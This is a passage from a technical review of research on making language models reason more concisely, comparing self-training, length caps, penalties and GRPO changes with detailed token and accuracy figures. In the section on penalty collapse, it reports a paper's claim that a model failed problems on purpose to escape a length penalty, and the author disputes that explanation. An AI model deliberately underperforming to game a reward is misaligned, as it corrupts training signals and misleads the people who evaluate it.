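The pass@k idea carries over to brevity if one counts only responses that are both correct and short. The AIME results of Zavidnyi and colleagues allow a rough estimate. The original Qwen3.5-4B gave a correct answer within 4,096 tokens in 1.1% of attempts, and the version trained with a 4K cap did so in 35.9%. If the original's chance were 1.1% on every problem, the number of attempts k needed to match the trained model would satisfy

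1 − (1 − 0.011)^k ≥ 0.359

which gives 41 attempts, or up to 168,000 tokens per problem. In practice the successes would cluster on the easier problems, so it would take more. The estimate is very uncertain because 1.1% corresponds to only two correct responses out of 180.

Forcing an answer from every trace at the limit raised the original model's accuracy considerably, to 9.4%. By the same calculation, it would then need at least five attempts, but the system would have to choose among up to five different answers.

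## Where the tokens saved by training come from

Splitting each trace where its answer settles shows whether training removed the rechecking afterward or shortened the work that leads to the answer. *Concise-9B* (Lorup, 2026) does this for 3,551 problems, comparing the open model Qwen3.5-9B with a version trained to write less.

Lorup used self-training, without a length penalty or reinforcement learning. In each of two rounds, the current model wrote four responses of up to 8K tokens to each of about 3,000 problems. Lorup kept the two shortest correct responses per problem and fine-tuned the model on them. Another 9% of the training examples came from a step in which the model read its four attempts and solved the problem again. Each round of fine-tuning took about an hour on one GPU.

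The result, Concise-9B, used 34% fewer tokens than the original on 8,983 new problems in mathematics, science, logic, code and general knowledge. With up to 32K thinking tokens per problem, it scored 82.0% and the original scored 82.2%, and the 95% interval for the difference lies within one percentage point of zero. It also kept its range of solutions. On a separate set of 498 problems, at least one of four samples was correct 92.0% of the time, compared with 91.9% for the original.

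### Finding where the answer settles

Lorup measured slack, the thinking after the answer settles, by cutting each finished trace at every multiple of 2,048 thinking tokens and forcing an answer at each cut. Suppose the forced answers for a 12,000-token trace are 12, 18, 18, 18 and 18, and the final answer is 18. The answer settles at the second cut, after 4,096 tokens, leaving 7,904 tokens of slack. If the fourth forced answer had been 12, the answer would not settle until the fifth cut.

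The hard set has 1,276 problems from mathematics competitions, the MATH collection and a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. The confirmation set has 2,275 easier problems from five areas. The table gives average thinking tokens per trace.

| Set | Model | All thinking | Before the answer settles | Slack | Slack share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Original | 16,057 | 7,379 | 8,677 | 54% |
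| Hard | Concise-9B | 10,753 | 6,349 | 4,403 | 41% |
| Confirmation | Original | 10,729 | 3,880 | 6,849 | 64% |
| Confirmation | Concise-9B | 6,814 | 3,521 | 3,293 | 48% |

Over both sets, training saved 4,414 thinking tokens per trace, and 86% of them came after the answer had settled. Slack fell by 51%, while thinking before the answer settled fell by only 12%. Most of the saving therefore came from stopping sooner, but Concise-9B still spends almost half its thinking on text that does not change its answer.

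The cuts are widely spaced, which affects the two models differently. A trace shorter than about 3,000 tokens has no cut, so all of it counts as work before the answer. Concise-9B wrote 822 such traces and the original model wrote 402. This difference probably hides some of the reduction before the answer and inflates the 86%. But the share rose to 93% when Lorup used only problems where both traces finished by themselves and ran to at least 4,096 tokens. That check is reassuring but not conclusive, because it leaves out the problems where Concise-9B's traces became very short.

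Slack is common in other models too. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that 41% to 52% of reasoning tokens in five models came after a trial answer first matched the final one. Slack also made up 59% of the thinking in traces that the original Qwen3.5-9B finished with a wrong answer, so the model often reached a wrong answer and kept reasoning without correcting it.

The model could usually give its final answer long before it stated it. Lorup also searched the traces for the point from which every explicit statement of an answer, such as "the answer is", matched the final answer. Only 5% to 11% of the thinking came after that point. A rule that stops the model once it states its answer would therefore miss most of the thinking done after the model could already give that answer.

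### Stopping sooner or getting there sooner

A 12% reduction in tokens before the answer settles suggests that Concise-9B reaches its answers with slightly shorter reasoning, but the reduction could also come from how the traces were cut. Lorup tested this more directly by recording the length at which Concise-9B stopped on each hard problem and comparing the original model's answer at that length. Lorup used the original's final answer if it had already finished, and a forced answer if it was still thinking.

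The original model solved 934 problems at its own full lengths and 866, or 68 fewer, when stopped where Concise-9B stops. Concise-9B solved 930, which is 64 more than the original solved at the same lengths.

Not all of those 64 problems are due to training. A trace that stops by itself has usually reached a conclusion, while a trace truncated at the same length may be cut off halfway through a calculation. The first trace would have an advantage even if the same model had written both.

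To measure this advantage, Lorup sampled three more traces per problem from the original model and treated each set as if it came from a trained model. These sets beat the forced answers of the original's first traces by 17, 32 and 9 problems, an average of about 19. Subtracting that average from Concise-9B's lead leaves 45 problems, with a 95% interval from 17 to 73. Concise-9B therefore reaches some answers at lengths where the original has not yet reached them, which stopping sooner cannot explain.

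The correction is probably too small. The fresh samples were as long as the original model's usual traces, so the first trace had often finished by that length. At Concise-9B's shorter lengths, the first trace would more often be unfinished, and a natural ending would be a bigger advantage. A stricter test would compare Concise-9B with fresh samples that happen to be equally short.

That test would also help separate shorter routes from elicitation. The training examples were mostly the model's own shortest correct responses, so on the 45 problems Concise-9B may be using routes that the original also took, but less often. The effect is also modest. The 45 problems are 3.5% of the hard set, whereas Qwen3.5-4B trained with a 4K cap beat its forced original by 26 percentage points on AIME. Training with that cap shortened AIME responses by about 80%, while self-training cut tokens on the hard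 set by 31%.

### What a simple stopping rule costs

On the hard set, the original model would give the same answers with 44% of the tokens if each trace ended where its answer settled, but finding that point requires hindsight. Lorup compared this with a rule that needs no hindsight and stops when three forced answers in a row agree. That rule used 45% of the tokens, but accuracy fell by 9.2 points. When the rule required only two agreeing answers, accuracy fell by 13.7 points.

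The rule fails because the original model often repeats a provisional answer several times before revising it. Accuracy falls less on the confirmation set, where stopping after three agreeing answers lowered it by 2.4 points and cut the token count to 56% of the original.

Concise-9B used 69% as many tokens as the original on the hard set and 67% as many on the confirmation set, with no clear loss of accuracy on either. Training looks better than the stopping rule here, but the rule also saved more tokens. A rule that waited longer before stopping would save fewer tokens and lose less accuracy. The published version of the method checks at every sentence and by default waits for ten agreeing answers. Lorup's comparison shows that this simple rule is a poor way to remove slack, but not how a better stopping rule would do at Concise-9B's token count.

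### Long problems and a terser model

The 32K limit obscures part of the accuracy lost through training. The original reached that limit on 213 hard problems and Concise-9B on 93. When Lorup let these traces continue to 80K tokens, the original gained 32 correct answers and Concise-9B gained 11. Concise-9B then solved 25 fewer of the 1,276 problems than the original, with an interval from 1 to 49. Fifteen of the 25 were among the 279 competition problems. On the other held-out sets, the two models remained equivalent within one point.

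Zavidnyi and colleagues saw the same reversal with training caps, but on a much larger scale. When forced to answer at 8K tokens, Concise-9B led by 27 problems on the hard set, or about 2 points, but the lead disappeared by 32K. Milder compression seems to reduce both the advantage at short lengths and the loss at long ones.

The same recipe cut tokens by only 1% to 4% on Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model from another developer. Before training, Olmo averaged 9,800 tokens per trace on the 498-problem set, about the same as Concise-9B after training. Qwen3.5-4B, the most verbose of the three original models at 18,200 tokens, had the largest reduction (43%).

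Lorup's explanation is that self-training can only choose among responses the model already writes, so it saves few tokens if even the long ones are fairly short. One would expect this if the method works by elicitation. But the evidence comes from three models, two of them from the same family, and Lorup developed the training settings on one of those two, so the settings may have suited Olmo less well.

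### Do length penalties save the same tokens?

Self-training and length penalties both use the current model's responses to make short correct responses more common. But self-training only imitates good examples, while a length penalty also makes long responses less probable, often over hundreds of training steps. Lorup's recipe also includes the reworked answers, and Lorup did not test how much they contributed. The 86% figure is therefore a guide to what length penalties remove, and stronger penalties would probably cut further into the work before the answer.

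In *APR*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide data for a rough check on several models trained with length rewards. They split each trace at the first sentence that states its final answer. A program finds this sentence by checking that it contains the answer and that either it has words that signal a conclusion or the next sentence starts a recheck. The paper reports the average thinking length and the share of it that comes after the split. Multiplying the two gives the approximate number of tokens after the split, and subtracting that from the average length gives the number before it.

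The table does this on MATH500 for 7-billion-parameter models, all trained from the same distilled DeepSeek model. MATH500 is the best of the test sets for this purpose because the analysis covers only traces that finished within 8,192 tokens. The smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter original model failed to finish 7% of its traces on MATH500, compared with 73% on AIME 2024.

| Model | Thinking tokens | Before the stated answer | After it | Share of saving after it |
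|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,384 | 1,304 | 1,080 | n/a |
| Arora and Zanette's penalty | 1,741 | 1,133 | 608 | 73% |
| LASER-DE | 1,247 | 950 | 297 | 69% |
| DLER | 1,128 | 814 | 314 | 61% |
| ShorterBetter | 1,090 | 947 | 143 | 72% |
| APR | 1,144 | 873 | 271 | 65% |

Most of the saving again comes after the answer, but the text before it also shrinks, by 13% with Arora and Zanette's penalty and by 38% with DLER's training cap. This fits the expectation that stronger penalties remove more of the text before the answer. The comparison with Concise-9B is loose because Chang and colleagues look for a written answer, while Lorup forces the model to give one. A model can often give its answer if forced to before it would have written it, so some of the text before the written answer may also be unnecessary.

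The APR model's reward never charges for text before the answer. A correct response earns

reward = 1 − β × (thinking tokens after the answer first appears)

and a wrong one earns nothing. For the 7-billion-parameter model, β was 0.0005, so 1,000 tokens of rechecking cost half the reward. The text before the answer still shrank by 33%. Chang and colleagues also trained on correctness with a limit of 8,192 tokens per response, and either could favour shorter derivations. Part of the reduction before the answer in the other rows may therefore also come from these sources and not from the length reward.

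Training can remove much more of the slack than Lorup's method did. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Length Compression in Large Reasoning Models*, measured the share of thinking that came after the first correct answer. It was 41% for the original 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 23% after training with ThinkPrune, which tightens a length cap in stages during training. Their method, LC-R1, rewards ending the thinking once the correct answer has appeared and penalizes ending it earlier. It reduced the share to 3% and shortened responses by 46% on average, with a relative accuracy loss of 1.8%.

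### What disappears from the text

In *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) examine which kinds of reasoning training removes. Their method, LASER, gives a bonus to correct responses below a target length. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the LASER-DE variant and used GPT-4.1-mini to label the reasoning behaviours in its AIME 2024 traces over the course of training. Backtracking, in which the model abandons a line of work, fell from over 30% of the labelled behaviours to just above 10%, while the share of verification stayed about the same. Since responses became about two thirds shorter, the model presumably did far fewer checks in total.

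When asked for 1 + 1, the original model repeatedly questioned its answer, while a LASER-trained version answered directly. Liu and colleagues also found that the trained model replaced wordy explanations with formulas on MATH500. The formulas would shorten the derivation, whereas fewer rechecks mainly shorten the text after the answer.

Yi, Wang and Li (2025), in *ShorterBetter*, found a clearer fall in checking. Their reward penalizes a response for differing in length from the shortest correct response in its group. They had a Gemini model label every sentence in traces from the original and trained 7-billion-parameter models. As a share of tokens on MATH, verification and self-correction fell by 14.1 percentage points and exploring alternatives fell by only 3.9 points, while steps that appear directly in the final solution rose by 15.6 points.

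The two studies may disagree about verification partly because they label passages differently. Yi and colleagues group self-correction with verification, while some of it would count as backtracking in the LASER study. Both studies also rely on another language model to classify each passage, and Yi and colleagues call for more rigorous measures.

Word counts are easier to reproduce. Bian and colleagues found that ExpThink training cut the number of words such as "but", "wait" and "alternatively" by 79%, and the number of reasoning steps by 63%, from 218 to 81. These words became about 43% rarer per step, so the training did not shorten all parts of the trace equally.

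However, such words are an unreliable sign of wasted thinking. In the LASER study, their frequency per token fell early in training and later rose while responses stayed short. Some reconsidering may be useful, and a model can do it briefly.

A penalty can also remove steps that the model needs. *PACE* (Feng, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a uniform penalty shortened a response from 258 tokens to 28, and the answer was wrong because the model skipped essential steps. In the paper's training run on MATH500, accuracy stayed high on simple problems but dropped sharply on hard ones. Removing slack cannot cause errors like this, because slack by definition comes after the answer has settled.

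Some methods produce a similar pattern without training. *DoubtLess* (2026) compares a small model's next-token probabilities under a brief and a verbose instruction, and uses the difference to steer generation. The steering halved the thinking after the correct answer first appeared and cut the thinking before it by a fifth. Concise-9B's reductions were 51% after and 12% before, though the two studies define the dividing point differently.

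Even a change of context can have this effect. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that a long input in the prompt shortened the text before the first candidate answer by 12% and the text after it by 36%. The original models could therefore already cut rechecking more than derivation, so the same pattern after training does not show that the model learned a new way to reason.

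## Which part of the training signal shortens reasoning

A training run that shortens reasoning combines a length penalty, an algorithm that turns rewards into updates, and a set of practice problems. Researchers have changed these one at a time to find out which shortens the traces and which lowers accuracy.

### A simple cap with a better algorithm

For DLER, Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA used no length penalty except a 4,000-token cap during training. They trained DeepSeek's 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter distilled models on about 40,000 competition-level problems, then tested them on five math problem sets with a limit of 32,000 tokens. The larger model's average response length fell 69%, from 7,747 tokens to 2,405, and its accuracy rose slightly on all five sets. The smaller model's average response length fell 77%, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 29.8% to 34.4%.

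Earlier attempts with caps had often lost accuracy. Liu and colleagues blame the training algorithm, GRPO, and changed three parts of it.

One change concerns the size of each update. GRPO compares a response with the others sampled for the same problem:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes a response with a positive advantage more probable, and a larger advantage has a stronger effect. Under a tight cap, only one response in a group of 16 may finish with the right answer. The group mean is then 0.0625 and the standard deviation 0.242, so GRPO gives that response an advantage of 3.9, almost four times the 1.0 that each successful response gets when half the group succeeds. DLER also subtracts the group mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which reduces the ratio in this example to 1.9. Accuracy on AIME kept falling during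 training with GRPO, but with batch-wise normalization it began to recover after about 100 steps and ended up around 3% better at a similar length.

DLER also raises the clipping limit. GRPO normally stops increasing a token's probability once an update has raised it by 20%, and DLER allows 28%. The limit affected only about 1% of tokens, but many of these were words that open a new line of reasoning, such as "Wait". Such words tend to have low probabilities, so a 20% increase is very small in absolute terms. With the higher limit, the model's output stayed varied instead of narrowing to a few kinds of response.

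The remaining change, dynamic sampling, replaces any problem whose 16 responses all earn the same reward. At the start of training, nearly half of the problems had no rewarded response, mainly because all 16 hit the cap. Later, all 16 responses were rewarded on about 40% of problems. Such a group provides no direct training signal, because every reward equals the group mean, so replacing it makes room for problems that do provide one. Without dynamic sampling, responses settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the cap, whereas with it they shortened quickly and then grew again toward the cap.

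Liu and colleagues added these changes one after another, so their experiments do not show how well each would work alone. But Bian and colleagues also found that the algorithm affects length. When they put GRPO's way of computing advantages back into ExpThink, accuracy stayed similar but responses became 1.6 to 1.8 times as long.

DLER's accuracy gains are relative to the original model. Liu and colleagues do not report a model trained equally long without a cap, so the benefit of practicing on 40,000 problems may have hidden a loss caused by shortening. When they applied a version of the recipe, with a 6,000-token cap, to Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, a stronger model, responses became about 55% shorter. Accuracy fell from 66.4% to 63.5% on AIME 2024 and slightly on MATH, but rose on the other three test sets. They suspect that the public training problems were too easy for this model.

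### What a more elaborate penalty adds

Liu and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model with DLER's algorithm and other length penalties, including LASER's bonus for short correct responses and a version of L1. The results lay along one frontier of the best accuracy available at each length, so changing the penalty gave shorter responses or higher accuracy, but not both. Models trained with LASER's reward and DLER's algorithm also beat the models that LASER's developers had released. Some of the advantage that papers attribute to a penalty may therefore come from the rest of the training. Training with the plain cap also takes less compute, because generation can stop at 4,000 tokens, while the other penalties need full-length responses.

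Nohara and colleagues provide some independent support. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with three methods of length control, keeping the rest of the training fixed, and accuracy varied with length in a similar way under all three.

These comparisons cover methods that use only a response's total length. Penalties that treat parts of a response differently may do better. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that a penalty on the whole response cut length by over 56%. The paper's full method, which spreads a penalty unevenly over the reasoning steps, had the same average accuracy as spreading it evenly, 53.4%, but produced much shorter responses. A fixed penalty for every step badly hurt accuracy on AIME.

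*ATTNPO* (2026) separates two effects of such targeting. Weakening the reward for steps it classed as redundant produced most of the shortening. Easing the penalty on necessary steps then improved accuracy and left length almost unchanged. These methods use information about which text is useful, which a response's total length cannot provide. Whether this information would still help with DLER's algorithm is unknown.

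### Many short answers in the time of one long one

Shorter responses also make it quicker to sample many of them at once. Liu and colleagues measured this on AIME 2024 with one GPU, counting a problem as solved if at least one response was correct. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Model | Responses per problem | Problems solved | Average time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
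| Original | 1 | 55.4% | 93 seconds |
| Original | 16 | 83.3% | 221 seconds |
| DLER | 1 | 55.6% | 24 seconds |
| DLER | 16 | 75.2% | 34 seconds |
| DLER | 256 | 83.3% | 85 seconds |

The DLER model can write 256 responses in less time than the original needs for one, so it is clearly better for someone with a perfect checker and a deadline. Without a checker, neither model can reach the 83.3%.

The original model does better if one counts responses or tokens instead of seconds. With 16 responses each, it solves 8 points more than the DLER model, which needs 16 times as many responses to match it. At the average AIME lengths that Liu and colleagues report, that is about 827,000 tokens per problem, compared with 212,000 for the original. The DLER model saves time because short responses can run side by side, which uses the GPU more efficiently. The gap was narrower for the smaller models,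 which both solved 63.3% of the problems with 8 responses each. With 16, the original led by 71.6% to 67.1%.

Training therefore seems to have reduced the variety of solutions that the 7-billion-parameter model tries, even though its accuracy on a single attempt did not fall. Reweighting towards short traces would have this effect if some problems are solved mostly by long ones.

Liu and colleagues also tested the models with every response cut off at 4,000 or 5,000 tokens, so only solutions finished by then counted. They drew up to 128 responses per problem, and the DLER models beat the originals at every sample count on both AIME 2024 and a set of olympiad problems. The originals might catch up with more samples, or with forced answers, which this test did not use.

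### Changing one part of a capped run

Zavidnyi and colleagues changed one part of the training at a time to find what caused the gain at short lengths and the loss at long ones. Their standard run trained Qwen3.5-4B with an 8K cap. The table shows AIME accuracy in percentage points above or below the original model, which scored 9.2% at 8K tokens and 78.8% at 64K.

| Training | At 8K | At 64K |
|---|---|---|
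| Standard: unfinished responses earn zero | +41.3 | −22.3 |
| Unfinished responses left out of the update | +29.2 | −19.1 |
| Extra penalty for the last 512 tokens before the cap | +35.0 | −28.8 |
| Unfinished responses scored by a forced answer | −2.2 | −1.6 |
| No division by response length | +39.3 | −23.1 |
| Weak drift penalty (β = 0.001) | +37.9 | −22.5 |
| Stronger drift penalty (β = 0.01) | +23.2 | −8.6 |
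| Easier problems | +11.6 | −6.8 |
| Harder problems | +34.2 | −24.2 |

Each row is a single training run tested on 60 problems. The uncertainty on most scores is about 10 points, so differences of a few points between rows mean little.

Forcing answers during training made by far the largest difference. When a response hit the cap, the model got up to 120 more tokens to state an answer, and a correct answer earned full reward, so an unfinished trace could earn as much as a finished one. Both the gain at 8K and the loss at 64K nearly disappeared. The tests did not force answers, so the table does not show whether this run improved the model's forced answers.

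The forced-answer run also helps rule out practice as the main source of the standard run's 41-point gain. Both runs used the same problems and the same number of updates, and both rewarded correct answers. If the gain came mainly from learning more mathematics, the forced-answer run should have improved too.

Penalizing unfinished responses is not essential. When Zavidnyi and colleagues left them out of the update, the model still gained 29 points at 8K. The remaining responses had all finished within the cap, and reinforcing the correct ones was enough to make finishing more common.

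How often the cap matters depends on the problems. The original model's responses exceeded 8K tokens 24% of the time on the easier problems, 79% on the standard set and 99% on the harder set. Training on the easier problems produced a smaller gain and a smaller loss, but the original model already solved 92% of them when given enough tokens, so they also offered less to learn from. The effect did not keep growing with difficulty. If 99% of responses are unfinished, fewer than 8% of groups of eight responses will contain a finished one, so most groups on the harder set would have provided no training signal at first.

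The stronger drift penalty kept more than half of the gain at 8K and removed more than half of the loss at 64K. The formula for ideal training does not predict this, because at β = 0.01 a reward of 1 would multiply the odds of a response by e^100. In a run of at most 300 steps, the penalty probably worked by slowing the model's drift.

GRPO's division by response length, a suspected cause of long wrong answers, made almost no difference. None of the changes kept both the full gain at 8K and the original's accuracy at 64K.

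DLER used a tighter cap and lost no accuracy on the DeepSeek models. Differences between the original models may explain part of this contrast. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model solved 55% of AIME 2024 with about 13,000 tokens per response, so it had less accuracy to lose than Qwen3.5-4B, which solved 79% of its AIME problems with about 27,000. DLER's run also used about 3.7 million responses (450 steps of 512 problems with 16 responses each), while the runs by Zavidnyi and colleagues used at most 77,000. Better optimization might therefore avoid some of the loss, but nobody has tried DLER's full recipe on Qwen3.5-4B and measured the resulting model at 64K.

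### Pressure to finish and the choice of examples

Zavidnyi and colleagues also trained the model to imitate its own correct responses, without any reward. They made two sets of examples with at most 4K tokens of reasoning. The natural set contained traces that ended on their own within 4K. For the other set, they cut longer traces at 4K, forced an answer, and kept those with correct answers. They trained on each set for the same number of steps.

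| Examples | At 8K | At 64K |
|---|---|---|
| Naturally short traces | −1.4 | +4.3 |
| Cut-off traces with forced answers | +9.3 | −38.4 |

Training on the cut-off traces taught the model to answer before it had finished reasoning. With 4K tokens, it scored 7.1%, close to the 9.4% that the original model reaches with answer forcing alone. Reinforcement learning with a 4K cap reached 35.9%, which strengthens the case that a capped run teaches the model more than to stop sooner.

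The naturally short traces had almost no effect, which seems to contradict the savings that Lorup obtained by self-training, but the two experiments chose their examples differently. Zavidnyi and colleagues kept any correct trace under a fixed length, whichever problem it came from. Lorup kept the shortest two of four responses to each problem.

Suppose the model writes four correct responses to an easy problem, with 2,000, 2,500, 3,000 and 3,500 tokens. A 4K limit keeps all four, and their average of 2,750 tokens is the model's usual length for that problem. Keeping only the shortest two of these lowers the average to 2,250 and teaches the model to write less than usual. A hard problem whose shortest correct response takes 10,000 tokens adds nothing to either set. A fixed limit therefore mostly collects responses of ordinary length to easy problems.

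*ChainPrune* (2026) supports this explanation. Models trained on the shortest correct responses produced the shortest outputs, those trained on medium-length ones produced longer outputs, and those trained on long ones produced the longest. These models were about equally accurate.

Zavidnyi and colleagues tested imitation only on AIME, so they could have missed a modest reduction in length on easier problems. Lorup's model shortened its responses least on competition mathematics, by 20% compared with 34% overall. Lorup also ran two rounds, so the later examples came from a model whose responses were already shorter.

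Pressure to finish and selection of existing short traces overlap, because a capped run also selects among responses to the same problem. Those that finish correctly receive more reward than those that do not. Unlike the imitation runs, a capped run repeats this selection hundreds of times with fresh responses, and it includes hard problems where traces only occasionally finish. One could test whether the reward does more than select by training through imitation on those rare traces, resampling after each round, and measuring how much of the 41-point gain this recovers.

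### When the penalty runs too long

A length penalty can eventually remove all the reasoning. Li, Duo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization*, designed a cautious penalty that applies only when all eight sampled responses to a problem are correct. Responses up to the median length are not penalized. Above the median, the penalty grows linearly with length, and the longest response loses its whole reward.

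The method worked well at first. On MiMo-7B-RL, a 7-billion-parameter model, 170 training steps shortened AIME responses by 18.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. After 385 steps, responses were 37.5% shorter and accuracy was 2.7 points lower. The method also worked on MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309-billion-parameter model. When that model was used as a coding agent on real software repairs, 100 training steps cut its token use by 67% and lowered its success rate from 72.1% to 70.3%.

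Every run by Li and colleagues that continued long enough collapsed, with the model giving wrong answers immediately and no reasoning before them. They varied the share of each batch that came from fully solved problems, to which the penalty applies, from 10% to 90%, and a larger share brought the collapse sooner. They recommend stopping training as soon as accuracy starts a sustained decline.

The paper attributes the collapse to cheating, in which the model fails a problem on purpose to escape the penalty. The reward formula makes this doubtful, because even the longest correct response earns 0, the same as a wrong one, and shorter correct responses earn more. A more likely cause is that the target length, the median, falls as the model's responses get shorter, so the longer half of the correct responses always loses reward, however short they have become. The model then also shortens its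 responses to problems that need long reasoning. Once all eight responses to such a problem are wrong, they earn equal rewards, so nothing pushes the model back toward longer reasoning.

A fixed cap does not reward shortening a response that already fits under it. When the cap is 4,000 tokens, a response of 3,000 earns as much as one of 1,000. In DLER's run, length fell at first and then rose again. ExpThink instead uses a moving target, the length of the shortest correct response so far. Bian and colleagues found that giving zero reward to correct responses well above that length led to very short responses and lower accuracy. Giving those responses 70% of the full reward instead of the usual 50% raised accuracy by 2 to 7 points on most test sets but lengthened responses by over 50%.

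Length penalties don't always have to be gradual, since DLER succeeded with a hard cap. Li and colleagues conclude that penalties must be gradual because a hard cutoff made their training unstable and produced long, repetitive responses. Their cutoff differed between problems and moved during training, which may have made it harder for the model to learn from.

Collapse may also depend on how much variety the training preserves. *Compress the Easy, Explore the Hard* (2026) combines a length penalty with a reward term that keeps the model's word choices varied. Stronger penalties shortened the model's responses further and lowered accuracy only slightly, to about the level of the original model. However, the experiment varied the strength of the penalty but not how long training ran.

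### After the penalty ends

If length-penalty training had permanently replaced long reasoning with something more efficient, responses should stay short after the penalty ends. Li and colleagues tested this by removing the penalty and continuing to train on correctness alone.

Training Qwen3-30B-A3B with the penalty for 15 steps shortened its responses by 21%. After another 145 steps without the penalty, they were 10% shorter than at the start. A second round of 10 steps with the penalty and 280 without left them only 3% shorter, though accuracy had risen by more than a point overall. MiMo-7B-RL's responses became 16% shorter over 20 steps with the penalty and returned to 97% of their original length after 90 steps without it.

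Most of the reduction in length therefore disappeared. During compression the models also wrote in clipped phrases and used "but" less often, and both changes largely reversed afterward. Training on correctness can itself lengthen responses, so the rebound might partly hide a lasting effect of the penalty. A run with the same correctness training but no penalty phase would show how much.

The shortest responses, which came from easy problems, stayed short in both models. Rewarding only correctness does not push the model back to its old length on such problems. On hard problems, very short traces may fail, so longer ones can become common again.

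## Whether trained models spend tokens according to difficulty

After most length-penalty training, models write much shorter responses to easy problems than to hard ones. The original models do this too, so the pattern alone doesn't show that training taught a model to judge difficulty. Xiang and colleagues' adaptive length penalty is the most direct attempt to teach this. They also measured how several trained models divide their tokens between easy and hard problems.

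### A penalty that grows with the solve rate

During training, the model writes K responses to each problem. The share that are correct, called the solve rate, serves as an estimate of how easy the problem is for the current model. The reward for a response is

reward = correct − β · length · max(solve rate, 1/K)

where "correct" is 1 or 0 and β sets the strength of the penalty. On a problem that the model always solves, each token costs β. On one that it never solves, each token costs β/K, a sixteenth as much if K is 16. The paper's abstract describes the penalty as scaling inversely with the solve rate, but in the formula the two rise together, as the design requires. The penalty also applies to wrong responses, which Arora and Zanette's does not.

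Xiang and colleagues applied this training for 100 steps to DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small reasoning model already trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning. The model's token use fell by about half with little loss of accuracy. The researchers then pooled the problems from MATH-500, AIME and an olympiad set, and sorted them by how often each model solved them. Their adaptation ratio compares the hardest 30% with the easiest 30%.

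| Model | Adaptation ratio |
|---|---|
| L1-Exact, given an exact length in the prompt | 1.01 |
| L1-Max, given a maximum length in the prompt | 1.36 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, the original model | 2.41 |
| ThinkPrune, trained with a cap that tightens in stages | 2.81 |
| Arora and Zanette's uniform penalty | 4.57 |
| Adaptive length penalty | 5.35 |

Training a model to follow a stated length removed nearly all of the original model's adaptation to difficulty. On some problem sets, L1-Max wrote less on the hardest problems than on those of medium difficulty.

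The uniform penalty has no term for difficulty, but training with it raises the ratio almost three quarters of the way from the original model's value to the value under the adaptive penalty. Theory predicts a rise like this, because the original model already produces some short correct traces for easy problems and a uniform penalty makes them more common.

### How much the solve rate contributes

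Xiang and colleagues set β to one ten-millionth, so a 10,000-token response to a problem that the model always solves loses only 0.001 of its reward. This penalty can still have a large effect because of how GRPO, their training algorithm, normalizes rewards. Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, point out that when every response in a group is correct, the only differences in reward come from length. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then scales these tiny differences up to normal size.

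Suppose all 16 responses to a problem are correct, half with 2,000 tokens and half with 4,000. Their rewards are 0.9998 and 0.9996, and the standard deviation is 0.0001. The short responses get an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1. This gap is as large as the one between right and wrong answers when half a group succeeds. Now suppose half the responses of each length are wrong. The standard deviation is then about 0.5, and the extra 2,000 tokens lower a correct response's advantage by about 0.0004.

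If the run used standard GRPO, a uniform length penalty of the same strength would therefore have given nearly the same updates as one scaled by the solve rate. All responses to a problem share the same solve rate, so it scales their length penalties equally. When the responses are all correct or all wrong, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of their rewards cancels that scaling. When some are correct and some are wrong, correctness outweighs length with or without the solve rate in the formula.

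The division would also undo the lighter penalty on the hardest problems. When all 16 responses are wrong, the shortest get the largest advantage, even though the formula penalizes length at only a sixteenth of the usual rate. Xiang and colleagues do not report a run that removes only the solve rate, which would measure its contribution directly.

### What else can raise the ratio

The adaptation ratio depends on the token limit used in testing, which was 4,096. The original model averaged 3,906 tokens on AIME, so most of its responses must have reached the limit. Since no average can exceed 4,096, a ratio of 5.35 means the easy responses averaged at most 766 tokens, and a ratio of 2.41 means they averaged at most 1,700. Under such a tight limit, the ratio mainly reflects how short the easy responses are.

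The same original model adapts its token use to difficulty more when its token limit is higher. *When2Think* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepScaleR-1.5B with a much higher limit. The model averaged 1,250 tokens on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, 4,703 on the hardest level and 8,473 on AIME 2024. It therefore used 3.8 times as many tokens on the hardest level as on the easiest, and 6.8 times as many on AIME as on the easiest.

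Sorting problems by each model's own solve rate tends to put problems on which a model gives long responses in its "hard" group, because a response that runs into the limit usually counts as wrong. The groups also contain different problems for different models. The models themselves differed in starting point, training data and number of training steps. ThinkPrune started from DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, which is less accurate than DeepScaleR.

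Even with a perfect measure of difficulty, the ratio of tokens spent on hard problems to tokens spent on easy ones can rise without the model judging which problems are hard. Suppose a model averages 2,000 tokens on easy problems and 4,820 on hard ones, a ratio of 2.41. If training removes 1,000 tokens of rechecking from every response, the averages fall to 1,000 and 3,820, and the ratio rises to 3.82. Removing about 1,350 tokens from every response would raise it to 5.35. Halving every response would save more tokens than removing 1,000 from each, but leave the ratio at 2.41.

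One of Xiang and colleagues' runs looks much like this example. Training cut the average MATH-500 response from 2,326 tokens to 646 and the average AIME response from 3,906 to 2,254. The savings were almost the same, at 1,680 and 1,652 tokens, but the ratio of the AIME average to the MATH-500 average doubled from 1.7 to 3.5. The full saving on AIME is probably larger, since the original model's responses would have been longer without the limit.

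Xiang and colleagues also mixed MATH-500 and AIME problems in varying proportions to see whether the model could handle an unknown mix of difficulties. As the share of AIME problems rose from zero to 60%, the average length of its output grew from about 500 tokens to 2,200. But the model answers each problem separately, so the average for a mixed set is the weighted average of its output lengths on the two kinds of problem. The test therefore adds little evidence beyond the ratio.

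### Ratios with fixed difficulty labels

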